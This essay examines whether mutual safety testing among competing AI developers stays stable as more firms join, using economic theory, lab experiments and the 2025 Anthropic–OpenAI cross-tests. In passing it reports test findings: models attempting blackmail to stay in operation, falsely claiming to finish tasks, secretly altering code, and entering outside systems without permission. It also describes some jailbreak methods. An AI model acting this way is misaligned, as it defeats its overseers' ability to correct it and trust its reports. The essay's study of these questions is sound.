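# Peer monitoring of safety among competing AI developers: does it hold up as their number grows?

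## What is peer monitoring, and what would it mean for it to be stable?

Peer monitoring is an arrangement in which the members of a group agree to check one another's conduct, with no authority above them. Villagers who share a forest or an irrigation canal often do this. Among AI developers, the firms that train advanced general-purpose models, it would mean testing one another's models or inspecting one another's safety practices. The obvious alternative is a central monitor, a single government agency, industry body or independent organisation that checks all of them. Much of peer monitoring's appeal is that it needs no such body. But it lasts only while each firm thinks it is worth the effort, and an agreement that three firms keep easily might fail with ten. Nobody has yet measured how peer monitoring changes as a group of AI developers grows. Most of the evidence comes from economic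 theory, laboratory games and other industries, and applying it to AI takes some care.

Suppose that three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, agree that before any of them releases a new model, the other two will test it for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have done something similar, each running its own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models already open to the public (OpenAI, 2025). With three firms, each tests two others, which makes six pairs of tester and tested, and with ten firms there would be ninety.

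### Finding, reporting and penalising

Monitoring here involves three jobs. Birch has to find the fault in Alder's model and report it to somebody who can act. If Alder ignores the report, somebody has to penalize Alder.

Accountants have long distinguished discovering a breach from reporting it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a 1981 definition that is still one of the two most used. It defines audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach and reports it. If Birch finds eight in ten serious faults and reports half of those it finds, it reports only four in ten overall.

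The third job matters because people are tempted to break rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how farmers and fishers govern shared water and fishing grounds. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she wrote that at the moment of temptation, a person often gains more by breaking a rule than by keeping it, unless someone detects the breach and imposes a sanction large enough to wipe out the gain. For example, an irrigator whose crop is dying will take water out of turn if he expects no consequences.

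Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà (2023), in *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment*, tested whether monitoring increases contributions to a group when there are no penalties. They put 932 people online into groups of four. In each round, members could keep tokens or pay them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each token paid in therefore increased the group's total earnings but reduced the payer's own. Groups whose members could learn what the others had paid, but could punish only themselves, contributed no more than groups without monitoring. Contributions rose only when other members, or an automatic mechanism, could take tokens from people who had paid in too little.

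That result may be too pessimistic for AI developers. The players were strangers with small sums at stake, and they lost nothing by being seen as selfish. A developer may lose customers if a rival publishes a bad test result about it, so the report can act partly as a penalty.

### A rival, an auditor, an authority

Alder could instead submit to a third-party auditor, an outside organisation that does not compete with it. The auditor is a central monitor only if it covers all developers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a good auditor needs freedom from commercial and political influence, deep expertise, and secure access to non-public information, such as the inner workings of models, training processes and interviews with staff.

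Birch compares well with auditing organisations on expertise. It trains similar models and knows from its own mistakes where they tend to go wrong, whereas Brundage and colleagues expect that some auditing organisations will have to work together to have all the expertise they need.

Birch has conflicting motives. It profits if Alder's launch is delayed, so it has reason to look hard for problems and perhaps to exaggerate them. But it also knows that Alder will soon be testing Birch's next model, which is a reason to go easy. Auditors face a similar conflict because the firm under audit usually pays them, and Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

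A rival's greatest weakness as a monitor is its lack of access. Alder will not readily show Birch how it trains its models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that when rival states evaluate models together, each may advance the other's capabilities, though jointly evaluating the systems that supervise models seems to carry less of that risk. Competing firms have much the same reason for caution. Even in its friendly exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI warned that differences in access and each side's familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult.

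Monitors also differ in power. A government agency can have the legal authority to fine Alder or block a release, and an auditor can withhold its approval. Birch can complain, publish, or leave the agreement, but it may hesitate to do any of these. In a laboratory study by Goeschl and Jarke (2016), participants had to pay a fee if they wanted to know how someone had behaved before deciding whether to punish them. The fee made punishment weaker and less well targeted, and people directly affected by the behaviour held back more often than uninvolved outsiders did.

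### Safety as a public good, and monitoring as a second one

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it. Safety among rival developers can be a public good because an accident at Alder may also harm Birch and Cedar. The harm may be direct, as when criminals use Alder's model to attack computer systems that all three depend on. Customers who can't tell the developers apart may stop trusting any of them. A frightened legislature may also pass a hasty law that binds every developer, however careful.

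Other industries offer some support for the last of these. Brundage and colleagues note that strict oversight of several technologies began only after major disasters. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which drove safety changes across the United States. They also explain that firms would then spend too little on safety, because each pays the whole cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Each can therefore free-ride, which means benefiting from a public good while others pay for it.

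AI safety is a public good to the extent that the harm from an accident spreads beyond the developer responsible, and nobody has measured how much of it does. Alder's accident might simply send Alder's customers to Birch. Brundage and colleagues also expect developers that pass rigorous audits to win business from governments and regulated industries, which would make part of the reward for safety private.

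To the extent that it does spread, checking is also a public good. If Birch spends a month on Alder's model and catches a dangerous fault, Cedar is safer without doing any work. Cedar could sign the agreement, run a token test and rely on Birch. Ostrom quotes the philosopher Jon Elster on the same difficulty in trade unions, where a worker who ostracises those refusing to join bears the unpleasantness himself while every member benefits. Elster called this a second-order free-rider problem. Rewarding the members who do punish only recreates the problem, because somebody has to provide the rewards.

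On this reasoning nobody would monitor anybody. Yet some groups do, and Ostrom wrote her book largely to find out how.

### What "stable" means

Ostrom's opening chapter, *Reflections on the Commons*, gives the example of two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they can, each earns nothing. If only one limits their herd, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Whatever the other does, a herder ends up one unit better off by overgrazing (11 instead of 10, or nothing instead of a loss of 1), so both overgraze and earn nothing. Economists call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than another set of choices would, as it does here.

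Monitoring is stable when each firm finds it worth continuing, given what the others do. Thorough testing by Alder, Birch and Cedar could be stable if a firm that tested less would lose something it valued, such as the other two firms' help in finding faults in its own models. But no testing at all may also be an equilibrium, because once Birch and Cedar have stopped, Alder may see little point in continuing alone.

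Much depends on how one firm's effort changes the value of another's. Efforts are strategic complements when more effort by one firm makes more effort worthwhile for another. Suppose a serious accident at Alder, Birch or Cedar would bring the same harsh law down on all three. While Birch and Cedar are careless, Alder's precautions do little to protect it, because the accident will probably happen at one of the other two. Once Birch and Cedar take care, Alder's precautions may determine whether the law is passed. Carelessness can spread through complements as easily as diligence. Efforts are strategic substitutes when more effort by one firm makes less effort worthwhile for another. If Birch finds a weakness that all three firms' models share and publishes the fix, Cedar can stop looking for it.

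### How monitoring can fail as firms join

The simplest way peer monitoring can fail is that no one checks. A missing test report is less conspicuous among twelve firms than among three, and each firm can assume that another has looked. The economist Mancur Olson, whose work Ostrom discusses, argued that people rarely act for a common interest unless their group is quite small or something compels them. He thought the outcome was open for medium-sized groups, which he defined by how noticeable each member's actions are rather than by a fixed number of members. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) mentions a similar argument about AI, made by some safety researchers, that a small number of developers is easier to monitor.

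Giving each model a named tester would prevent developers from leaving the testing to someone else, though the tester might still be reluctant to do it. DeAngelo and Gee (2018), in *Peers or Police?*, arranged groups of four students in a ring, so that each could check only the neighbour on one side and no one else could check that neighbour. The students played ten rounds of a game much like the one with the common pot, and a check cost one dollar. They paid for it only 25 to 28 percent of the time. The design made it impossible to free ride on another checker, so something else must explain the low rate. The simplest explanation is that students preferred keeping the dollar to having the chance to punish.

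Firms may also find a problem and not report it publicly. Suppose Birch finds that Alder's new model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. Birch tells Alder, and Alder launches the model anyway. Going public would damage Birch's working relationship with Alder, give Alder a reason to look for something embarrassing about Birch, and perhaps alarm regulators about the whole industry. As more firms join, Birch has less reason to speak up itself, because another firm might do it instead.

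A third possibility is that the checks continue as a formality. The tests run on schedule and the reports appear, but no release ever changes because of them. Brundage and colleagues fear that professional audits could likewise decay into a "checkbox exercise". This failure is hard to see from outside. Counting tests would miss it, and counting the releases that a test delayed or altered would come closer, although a low count might also mean that the models were safe. An agreement to test once, before release, could also become a formality if its terms never change, even if everyone stays diligent. AI systems change so often that, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

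A newcomer that never signs the agreement poses a different problem. The original members may keep checking one another as faithfully as before, but they then carry burdens that the newcomer avoids, and the public stays exposed to what Brundage and colleagues call the industry's "weakest links".

### Collapse is one thing, being outperformed another

Peer monitoring can be stable even when another arrangement would work better. Suppose that the agreement between Alder, Birch and Cedar catches six in ten serious faults every year, and that all three are content to continue it. A central monitor with access to training records might still catch eight in ten for the same money.

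Claims about a size threshold, the number of firms above which central monitoring gives a better result than peer monitoring, are of this kind. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) makes one. In its simplest model, a regulator chooses between central and decentralised monitoring for a network of identical production units whose efforts are complements. Central monitoring costs more to run but takes fuller account of how the units affect one another, and it gives the better result beyond some network size. This result does not require decentralised monitoring to break down. The regulator sets the intensity of monitoring under either system, so the model does not address whether a firm would keep monitoring its rivals.

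Conversely, a central authority can make matters worse when cooperation fails. Ostrom shows this with her two herders, who are already overgrazing and earning nothing. An authority then fines overgrazers 2 units. If it never makes a mistake, both herders hold back and earn 10 each. But if it judges correctly only 70 percent of the time, missing some overgrazers and fining some of the innocent, the average fine is 1.4 for overgrazing and 0.6 for holding back. That difference of 0.8 is less than the one unit a herder gains by overgrazing, so both keep overgrazing and now lose 1.4 each. The authority has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to change their behaviour. Her figures are only an illustration, but an agency that struggled to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one would face the same difficulty.

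Cost can also determine whether peer or central monitoring is better. In the experiment by Goeschl and colleagues, every member had to pay a fee each round under central monitoring, while under peer monitoring members paid only when they chose to monitor. Groups had more money left after expenses under peer monitoring. All the groups had four members, so the experiment cannot show whether that advantage would last in larger groups.

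A central monitor can also fail to get set up. DeAngelo and Gee replaced the ring in some of their groups with a shared scheme, in which everyone could learn about everyone if all four members pledged a dollar. The two arrangements did about equally well when the experimenters made checking automatic. When members had to choose to pay, the shared scheme was almost never funded. It exposed between 0.00 and 0.04 people per round on average, against 0.86 to 0.98 in the ring, and members put about 1.7 of their 5 tokens into the common pot, against 2.7. Individuals were, if anything, slightly more willing to pay for the shared scheme (34 percent of the time), but a single refusal was enough to block it, and the heaviest free riders had good reason to refuse. Unanimity is a strict requirement, but when pilot sessions required only three pledges out of four, the share of members who pledged fell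 by nearly half. An industry body funded by voluntary fees would need Alder's consent, unlike a government agency with powers of compulsion.

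## What checking of one another do AI developers do today?

AI developers do very little checking of one another. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models once, in the summer of 2025. Larger groups of developers have agreed to warn one another about dangers and to have their safety controls audited, but no published account of those agreements describes a right for members to inspect one another.

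### The tests of summer 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI ran the tests in June and July 2025 and published the results in late August. OpenAI examined two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic examined four of OpenAI's: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as the Claude models can also do. Each firm used tests it had built for its own purposes, and each relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

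OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API, the connection that customers' software uses. Its staff could read Claude's answers and reasoning but could not see how Anthropic had trained the models. Some tests measured whether a model keeps following its operator's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them, for instance by coaxing it to reveal a secret password. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on the password test.

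OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, phrasings meant to make a model answer a request it should refuse. It disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models resisted most of these attempts but seemed to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from the grading software, which tended to mark a roundabout refusal as a failure. OpenAI published this explanation with the scores, although the raw scores alone would have made its rival look worse.

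The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of factual questions when web search was turned off. OpenAI's o3 declined far less often. On a test about real people, it gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models did, but it also made more things up. In the last group of tests, OpenAI put the models into 13 staged situations that tempt a model to deceive, and ran each one 100 times. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task and can falsely claim to have finished it. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deception, and the two companies' models had almost the same rate overall.

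Anthropic focused on long and unusual conversations. An automated investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Of OpenAI's models, o3 did best, and it did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help a simulated user with drug synthesis, biological weapons or a terrorist attack, often after little more than a direct request. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up endorsing a simulated user's delusions. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which may have biased the results.

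The exercise worked fairly well as a way of finding and reporting faults. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing, fell outside its own priorities, as one would hope from an outside check. Both firms published results that were awkward for the other, and some that were awkward for themselves. They also hoped the results would help business customers choose between models, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, and losing customers would be a penalty of sorts.

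But the tests could not have delayed a launch, because every model in them was already on sale. They did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August, a few weeks before the results came out. OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had found, but it also said it had already been working on them, so it is hard to say whether the tests changed anything. Some of Anthropic's tests also depended on writing the opening words of a model's answer to see how the model would continue, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

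Anthropic soon revoked the special access in a dispute over its terms of use, according to the news item *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Both firms said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

### A second round that fell through

In 2026 the two firms tried to make the arrangement more formal, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 gives the proposed terms in its summary of that reporting, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each firm API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones. Each firm would have promised not to keep the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage before the firms dropped the deal "for unknown reasons", according to a news summary quoted in Ehsan (2026),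 *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

The idea has prominent supporters. Ehsan reports that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, has proposed something similar, and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". But as of early December 2026, there was no public record of a completed repeat of the 2025 exercise, or of any version with a third developer.

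A developer can also test a rival's public models without asking. In a project with close ties to Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot in simulated workplace scenarios. They published transcripts in which some models secretly altered code or helped a user hide fraud. They warn against ranking the models on these results, because they had refined the scenarios by trial and error against particular models.

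Testing of this kind covers more developers than the 2025 agreement did, and no developer can opt out once its model is public. An agreement between rivals is therefore most useful when it provides access that outsiders can't otherwise get, especially to models before release. The 2025 exercise did not provide pre-release access, and the 2026 draft would not have either.

### The Frontier Model Forum

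Leading AI developers work together on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they support. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023. In June 2026, its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members, those four plus Amazon and Meta.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that members may share: weaknesses in models, such as a new jailbreak; attempts to break into models or tamper with them; and "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could operate on its own in dangerous ways.

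A firm has good reason to want to hear about a rival's jailbreaks. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the simple jailbreak of asking how people did some harmful thing in the past sometimes worked on both Claude models, and worked more often on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A warning from whichever firm noticed it first would have helped the other.

Each member decides what to share under the Forum's agreement, though, and none of the listed categories lets Google, for example, inspect a Meta model to see whether Meta has left something out. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the sharing is voluntary, and the Forum worked out its scope with the firms' lawyers. The full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how or whether the agreement is enforced, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part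 to solve exactly this problem*.

Members do seem to use it. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that firms had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. This is the Forum's own account, and it would be more persuasive with a count of what each member had contributed. Outsiders could not tell if a member was free riding by taking every warning and offering none.

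The best-known case of sharing concerned a threat from outside the group. In April 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting distillation by Chinese firms, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a web article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. All three lose money when someone copies their models, so each had a private reason to share. It is harder to know whether they would be as open about a dangerous fault in one of their own models.

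### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that other technology leaders, including Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended without signing.

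Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls and audits that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls that track what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure its models do not break into other systems.
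2. A team inside the company that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside, who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company deals with the problems.

None of these layers gives a rival any part in the checking. The outside auditor in the third layer has to be independent, which a competitor would hardly be. The findings go to the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or show them to the other signers, so Anthropic might never hear of a serious weakness found by OpenAI's auditor. The signers' only joint task is to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. Those meetings could eventually lead to mutual inspection, but so far each firm has promised under the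 Accord only to check itself and hire someone to check it again. The Accord doesn't create a central monitor either, since nothing in these accounts requires the six firms to use the same auditor.

The Accord also has no penalties. Mascellino reports that it creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The Accord allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Trump suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, but according to Kanchwala it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

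The wording about models that break into other systems followed several real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. According to Mascellino, the developer responsible disclosed the incident in each case. These faults appeared inside the firms' own test environments, where rivals could not see them.

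### Who is inside and who is outside

The list below has twelve AI developers. Eight belong to the Forum or signed the Accord, and the other four are well-known developers that have done neither. The selection involves some judgement, since a stricter list would drop Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, and a longer one would add several more Chinese firms.

| Developers | Mutual tests, 2025 | Forum | Accord |
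|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot | No | No | No |
| **Total taking part** | **2** | **6** | **6** |

The two firms that tested each other in 2025 needed two sets of tests, one in each direction. If every developer had to test every other, the Forum's six members would need 30 sets, the eight firms in the Forum or the Accord would need 56, and all twelve developers would need 132. Twelve sets would be enough if each developer had a single assigned tester, as in the ring of students that DeAngelo and Gee set up, but then only one rival would test each model.

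OpenAI found the 2025 tests fairly straightforward to run. It said more shared tools and standard methods would make future rounds easier, and thought independent bodies such as the British and American government institutes could be especially useful for this. Without common methods, a developer in a group of twelve might have to deal with eleven different sets of tests, each with its own grading errors to dispute.

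The four developers outside both groups differ from most of those inside. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese, Mistral is French, and all four have published the weights of at least some of their models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them can run the model on their own computers. Some firms in the groups, including Meta and OpenAI, have also published weights.

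Published weights make checking easier because a rival can download the model and study it for as long as it likes, without permission. But the results are less useful, because if Anthropic, for example, finds a dangerous fault, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Checking before release therefore matters more for these models than for those the developer can switch off, but no arrangement among rivals provides for such checks.

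The missing firms may also be the ones that most need checking. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. None of them belonged to the Forum, and only xAI later signed the Accord. The grades are only a rough guide, because the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and they rest on its reviewers' judgement. But they do suggest that adding more firms would mean adding some that start well behind the present members on safety, which is a different problem from adding more firms like Anthropic and OpenAI.

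Politics makes the Chinese firms especially hard to include. The three American developers that shared distillation data through the Forum were treating Chinese firms as a threat, so letting those firms test American models would be a large change.

### Secrets, security and liability

Thorough testing shows where a model breaks. Ehsan points out that the company best able to exploit this knowledge is a direct competitor, and that firms would normally protect it as a trade secret. He also observes that openness hurts a firm commercially right away, while the safety benefit is spread widely. This is the public-good problem again, though here the sacrifice is the information the tested firm gives away rather than the tester's time.

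Distillation is a particular worry, because a rival that can put many questions to a model also collects answers it could use to copy the model. The 2026 draft's promise not to keep data would have addressed this in principle, but each firm would have had to trust the other to keep the promise or find a way to check.

Better tests are harder to secure. The 2025 exercise needed relaxed safeguards, and a serious test before release would need access to a model that its developer is still guarding from thieves. Each additional tester adds people and computers through which a thief could reach the model. A developer can vet the staff involved and agree on a secure room with one partner, but with eleven it would probably have to rely on the weakest security among them. This is one reason to expect mutual inspection to become less thorough in a larger group, even if everyone stayed willing.

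Legal liability is another obstacle. If Anthropic warned OpenAI in writing about a fault, and OpenAI launched the model anyway and someone came to harm, the warning would be evidence in court that OpenAI knew. Musk said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that joining a testing agreement exposes a firm to a paper trail that firms outside it avoid, so a voluntary agreement may be unstable.

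This argument has some merit, but the same liability would also give a rival's report some force, because the prospect of a lawsuit would supply the penalty that the rival cannot impose. However, firms can see this before they sign. Ehsan is an investment writer offering his own analysis, and nobody has shown that liability or distillation ended the 2026 talks.

### Does competition law stand in the way?

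Developers often mention antitrust law as a reason for caution. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that antitrust law already leaves considerable room for safety work, and that much of the deterrent is uncertainty about the law. A firm that thinks it would probably win in court may still decide that a collaboration isn't worth the expense and bad publicity of a case. He suggests that this may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only released models in 2025, but the firms have not confirmed it. Federal guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations between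 competitors that were unlikely to do harm, until the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

The argument that antitrust law leaves room for developers to cooperate on safety rests partly on existing statutes. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and a firm that loses an antitrust suit pays for the actual harm instead of three times as much. The act covers testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts firms from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats, which might cover some of what Forum members send one another. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan in advance.

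OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited airlines as an industry in which competitors help one another on safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), of which OpenAI is a member, seems less sure and has called for clearer frameworks and protections for firms that share information.

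The law is least favorable to agreements among rivals to withhold something. The hardest case Felstead considers is a pact to pause development whenever a model fails a safety test. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but it is also an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which the Sherman Act was meant to prevent and the research statute expressly excludes.

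Developers who monitor one another are therefore on fairly safe legal ground when they find and report faults, but not when they jointly impose a penalty. If Google tested an OpenAI model and OpenAI then decided alone to postpone the launch, a court would have little to object to. If the two had agreed beforehand that neither could launch without the other's approval, a court might well see competitors controlling each other's products. The concern would presumably grow as more developers joined, since an agreement among nearly all of them leaves customers with few alternatives.

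In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this may have harmed paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company would not wait for one. The suit concerns slowing development rather than testing, and its claims are only allegations. Still, it shows that reassurance from the government would not remove all the legal risk, because private citizens can also sue.

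Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. In mid-September, Claims Journal said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. The exemption would make the Forum's kind of sharing legally safer. As reported, it covers only information sharing, so an agreement to delay a rival's launch would probably still carry legal risk.

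## Why would a firm bother to watch its rivals, and does the reason weaken as firms are added?

Checking a rival's model takes skilled staff and computing time, and much of the resulting safety benefits other firms. A developer might still do it, either because it shares in that safety or because it gains business when a rival is embarrassed. In standard economic theory, the first motive leads to too little checking, though rarely none, and the shortfall often grows as firms join. The second motive can be strong in a small group but disappear in a large one. In experiments with students and a study of forest households, larger groups did better than the theory predicts, but nobody has run such a test on AI developers.

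### Steady effort, growing shortfall

Suppose that every firm gains b from each unit of checking, whoever does it, and that doing m units costs a firm cm²/2. Each further unit then costs more than the last, as it would if the firm had to pull engineers off increasingly urgent projects. The next unit costs about cm, so the firm keeps checking until cm equals b, which gives m = b/c.

For example, suppose a day of testing is worth $12,000 to every firm and c is 1. Alder's twelfth day then costs it about $12,000, so it stops there. It would stop at the same point with two rivals or twenty, because neither their number nor their effort changes what another day costs Alder or what Alder gets from it. Twelve days each is an equilibrium in a group of any size, so this monitoring is stable.

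It is also far too little. With three firms, one more day of testing by Alder is worth $36,000 to the group, and the group would do best if each firm tested for 36 days. In general, the best effort per firm is nb/c, which is n times what each firm chooses. Whatever the values of b and c, the firms get only (2n−1)/n² of the net gain they could have had, which is 56 percent for three firms and 17 percent for eleven.

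Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". He meant both that larger groups fall further short of the ideal amount of a collective good and that they are less likely to provide even a minimal amount. The calculation above supports only the first claim. Each firm is better off in the group of eleven than in the group of three, because ten others are testing instead of two.

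The number of firms that need testing grows too. Each developer's models still get 12 days of testing in total, but split among more testers. With three firms, Alder can spend six days on each of its two rivals. With twelve, it has about one day for each of its eleven rivals, so if setting up the tests takes a day, it has almost no time left to run them.

### When the benefit levels off

Testing probably finds less on the hundredth day than on the first. Suppose the value of another day starts at $12,000 for each firm and falls by $1,000 with every day the group has already done, so testing beyond 12 days in total is useless. A firm now stops when the value of the next day, 12 minus the group's total, equals its own cost, m (both in thousands of dollars). If all n firms behave alike, each tests for 12/(n+1) days.

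| Number of firms | Days per firm, steady benefit | Best for the group | Days per firm, benefit levels off | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 12 | 132 | 1 | 1.1 |

In this example, each firm's effort falls from 4 days to 1 because other firms' testing leaves less for it to find. But total testing rises from 8 days to 11, and the group gets closer to its ideal. An outsider therefore couldn't tell whether monitoring was working just from how each developer's effort changed as new ones joined. In the first example, effort stays steady while the shortfall grows.

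Which example is closer to AI depends on the faults. Some jailbreaks work on many developers' models, so once a firm has found and shared such a jailbreak, the others gain little by looking for it. But testing Birch's model won't reveal a fault in the way Alder trained its own. If every developer's models have their own 12 days of useful testing, each firm does six days however many firms there are. The amount that would be best for the group rises from eight days per firm when there are two firms towards 12 when there are many. The shortfall therefore grows as firms are added, but each firm always does at least half of what would be best.

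In the cases so far, every firm does some testing, but some firms will free ride completely if there is a cost to getting started. Suppose again that 12 days of testing are enough for the whole group, and that a firm must first spend $3,000 on a testing team. Before the cost of the team, taking part is worth $4,000 to each firm when five are testing, but only about $2,900 when six are. Testing therefore continues, but at most five firms will do it, even in a group of fifty.

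These examples also assume that all firms are alike. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) objected to Olson's pessimism because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. If Google joined a testing agreement between two start-ups, it could probably afford more testing than both of them together. A start-up that joined as the fourth member would add less, and might create more testing work than it carried out.

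### One report is enough

Reporting a breach differs from looking for one because a single report may be enough. Diekmann analysed such situations in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that several firms know Alder has released a dangerous model in breach of the agreement. Every firm gains b if at least one of them reports it, and nothing if none does. A firm that reports loses c, which now stands for the total loss from reporting, including legal fees and the damage to its relationship with Alder.

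Since b is larger than c, a firm that knew the others would stay silent would report, but each would prefer that another firm did. For each firm, there is an equilibrium in which it reports and the rest stay silent. Without some way of choosing the reporter, the firms may have to guess which of them will report.

Game theorists usually model this guessing by assuming that every firm reports with the same probability. That is an equilibrium only if a firm does equally well by reporting or staying silent. A firm that reports gets b − c for certain, while a firm that stays silent gets b unless all the others stay silent too. The two are equal when the chance that all the others stay silent is c/b. The chance that nobody reports is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)), where n is the number of firms in a position to report.

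Here are the results when a report costs a fifth of what it is worth to each firm (c/b = 0.2):

| Firms able to report | Chance that a given firm reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 12 | 14% | 17% |
| 20 | 8% | 18% |

As firms are added, each becomes much less likely to report a breach, but the chance that none of them reports never exceeds 20 percent. If it did, a firm would expect the others to stay silent often enough that it would do better to report the breach itself. The chance that at least one firm reports therefore falls towards a limit, and it falls more between two firms and five than between five and a hundred.

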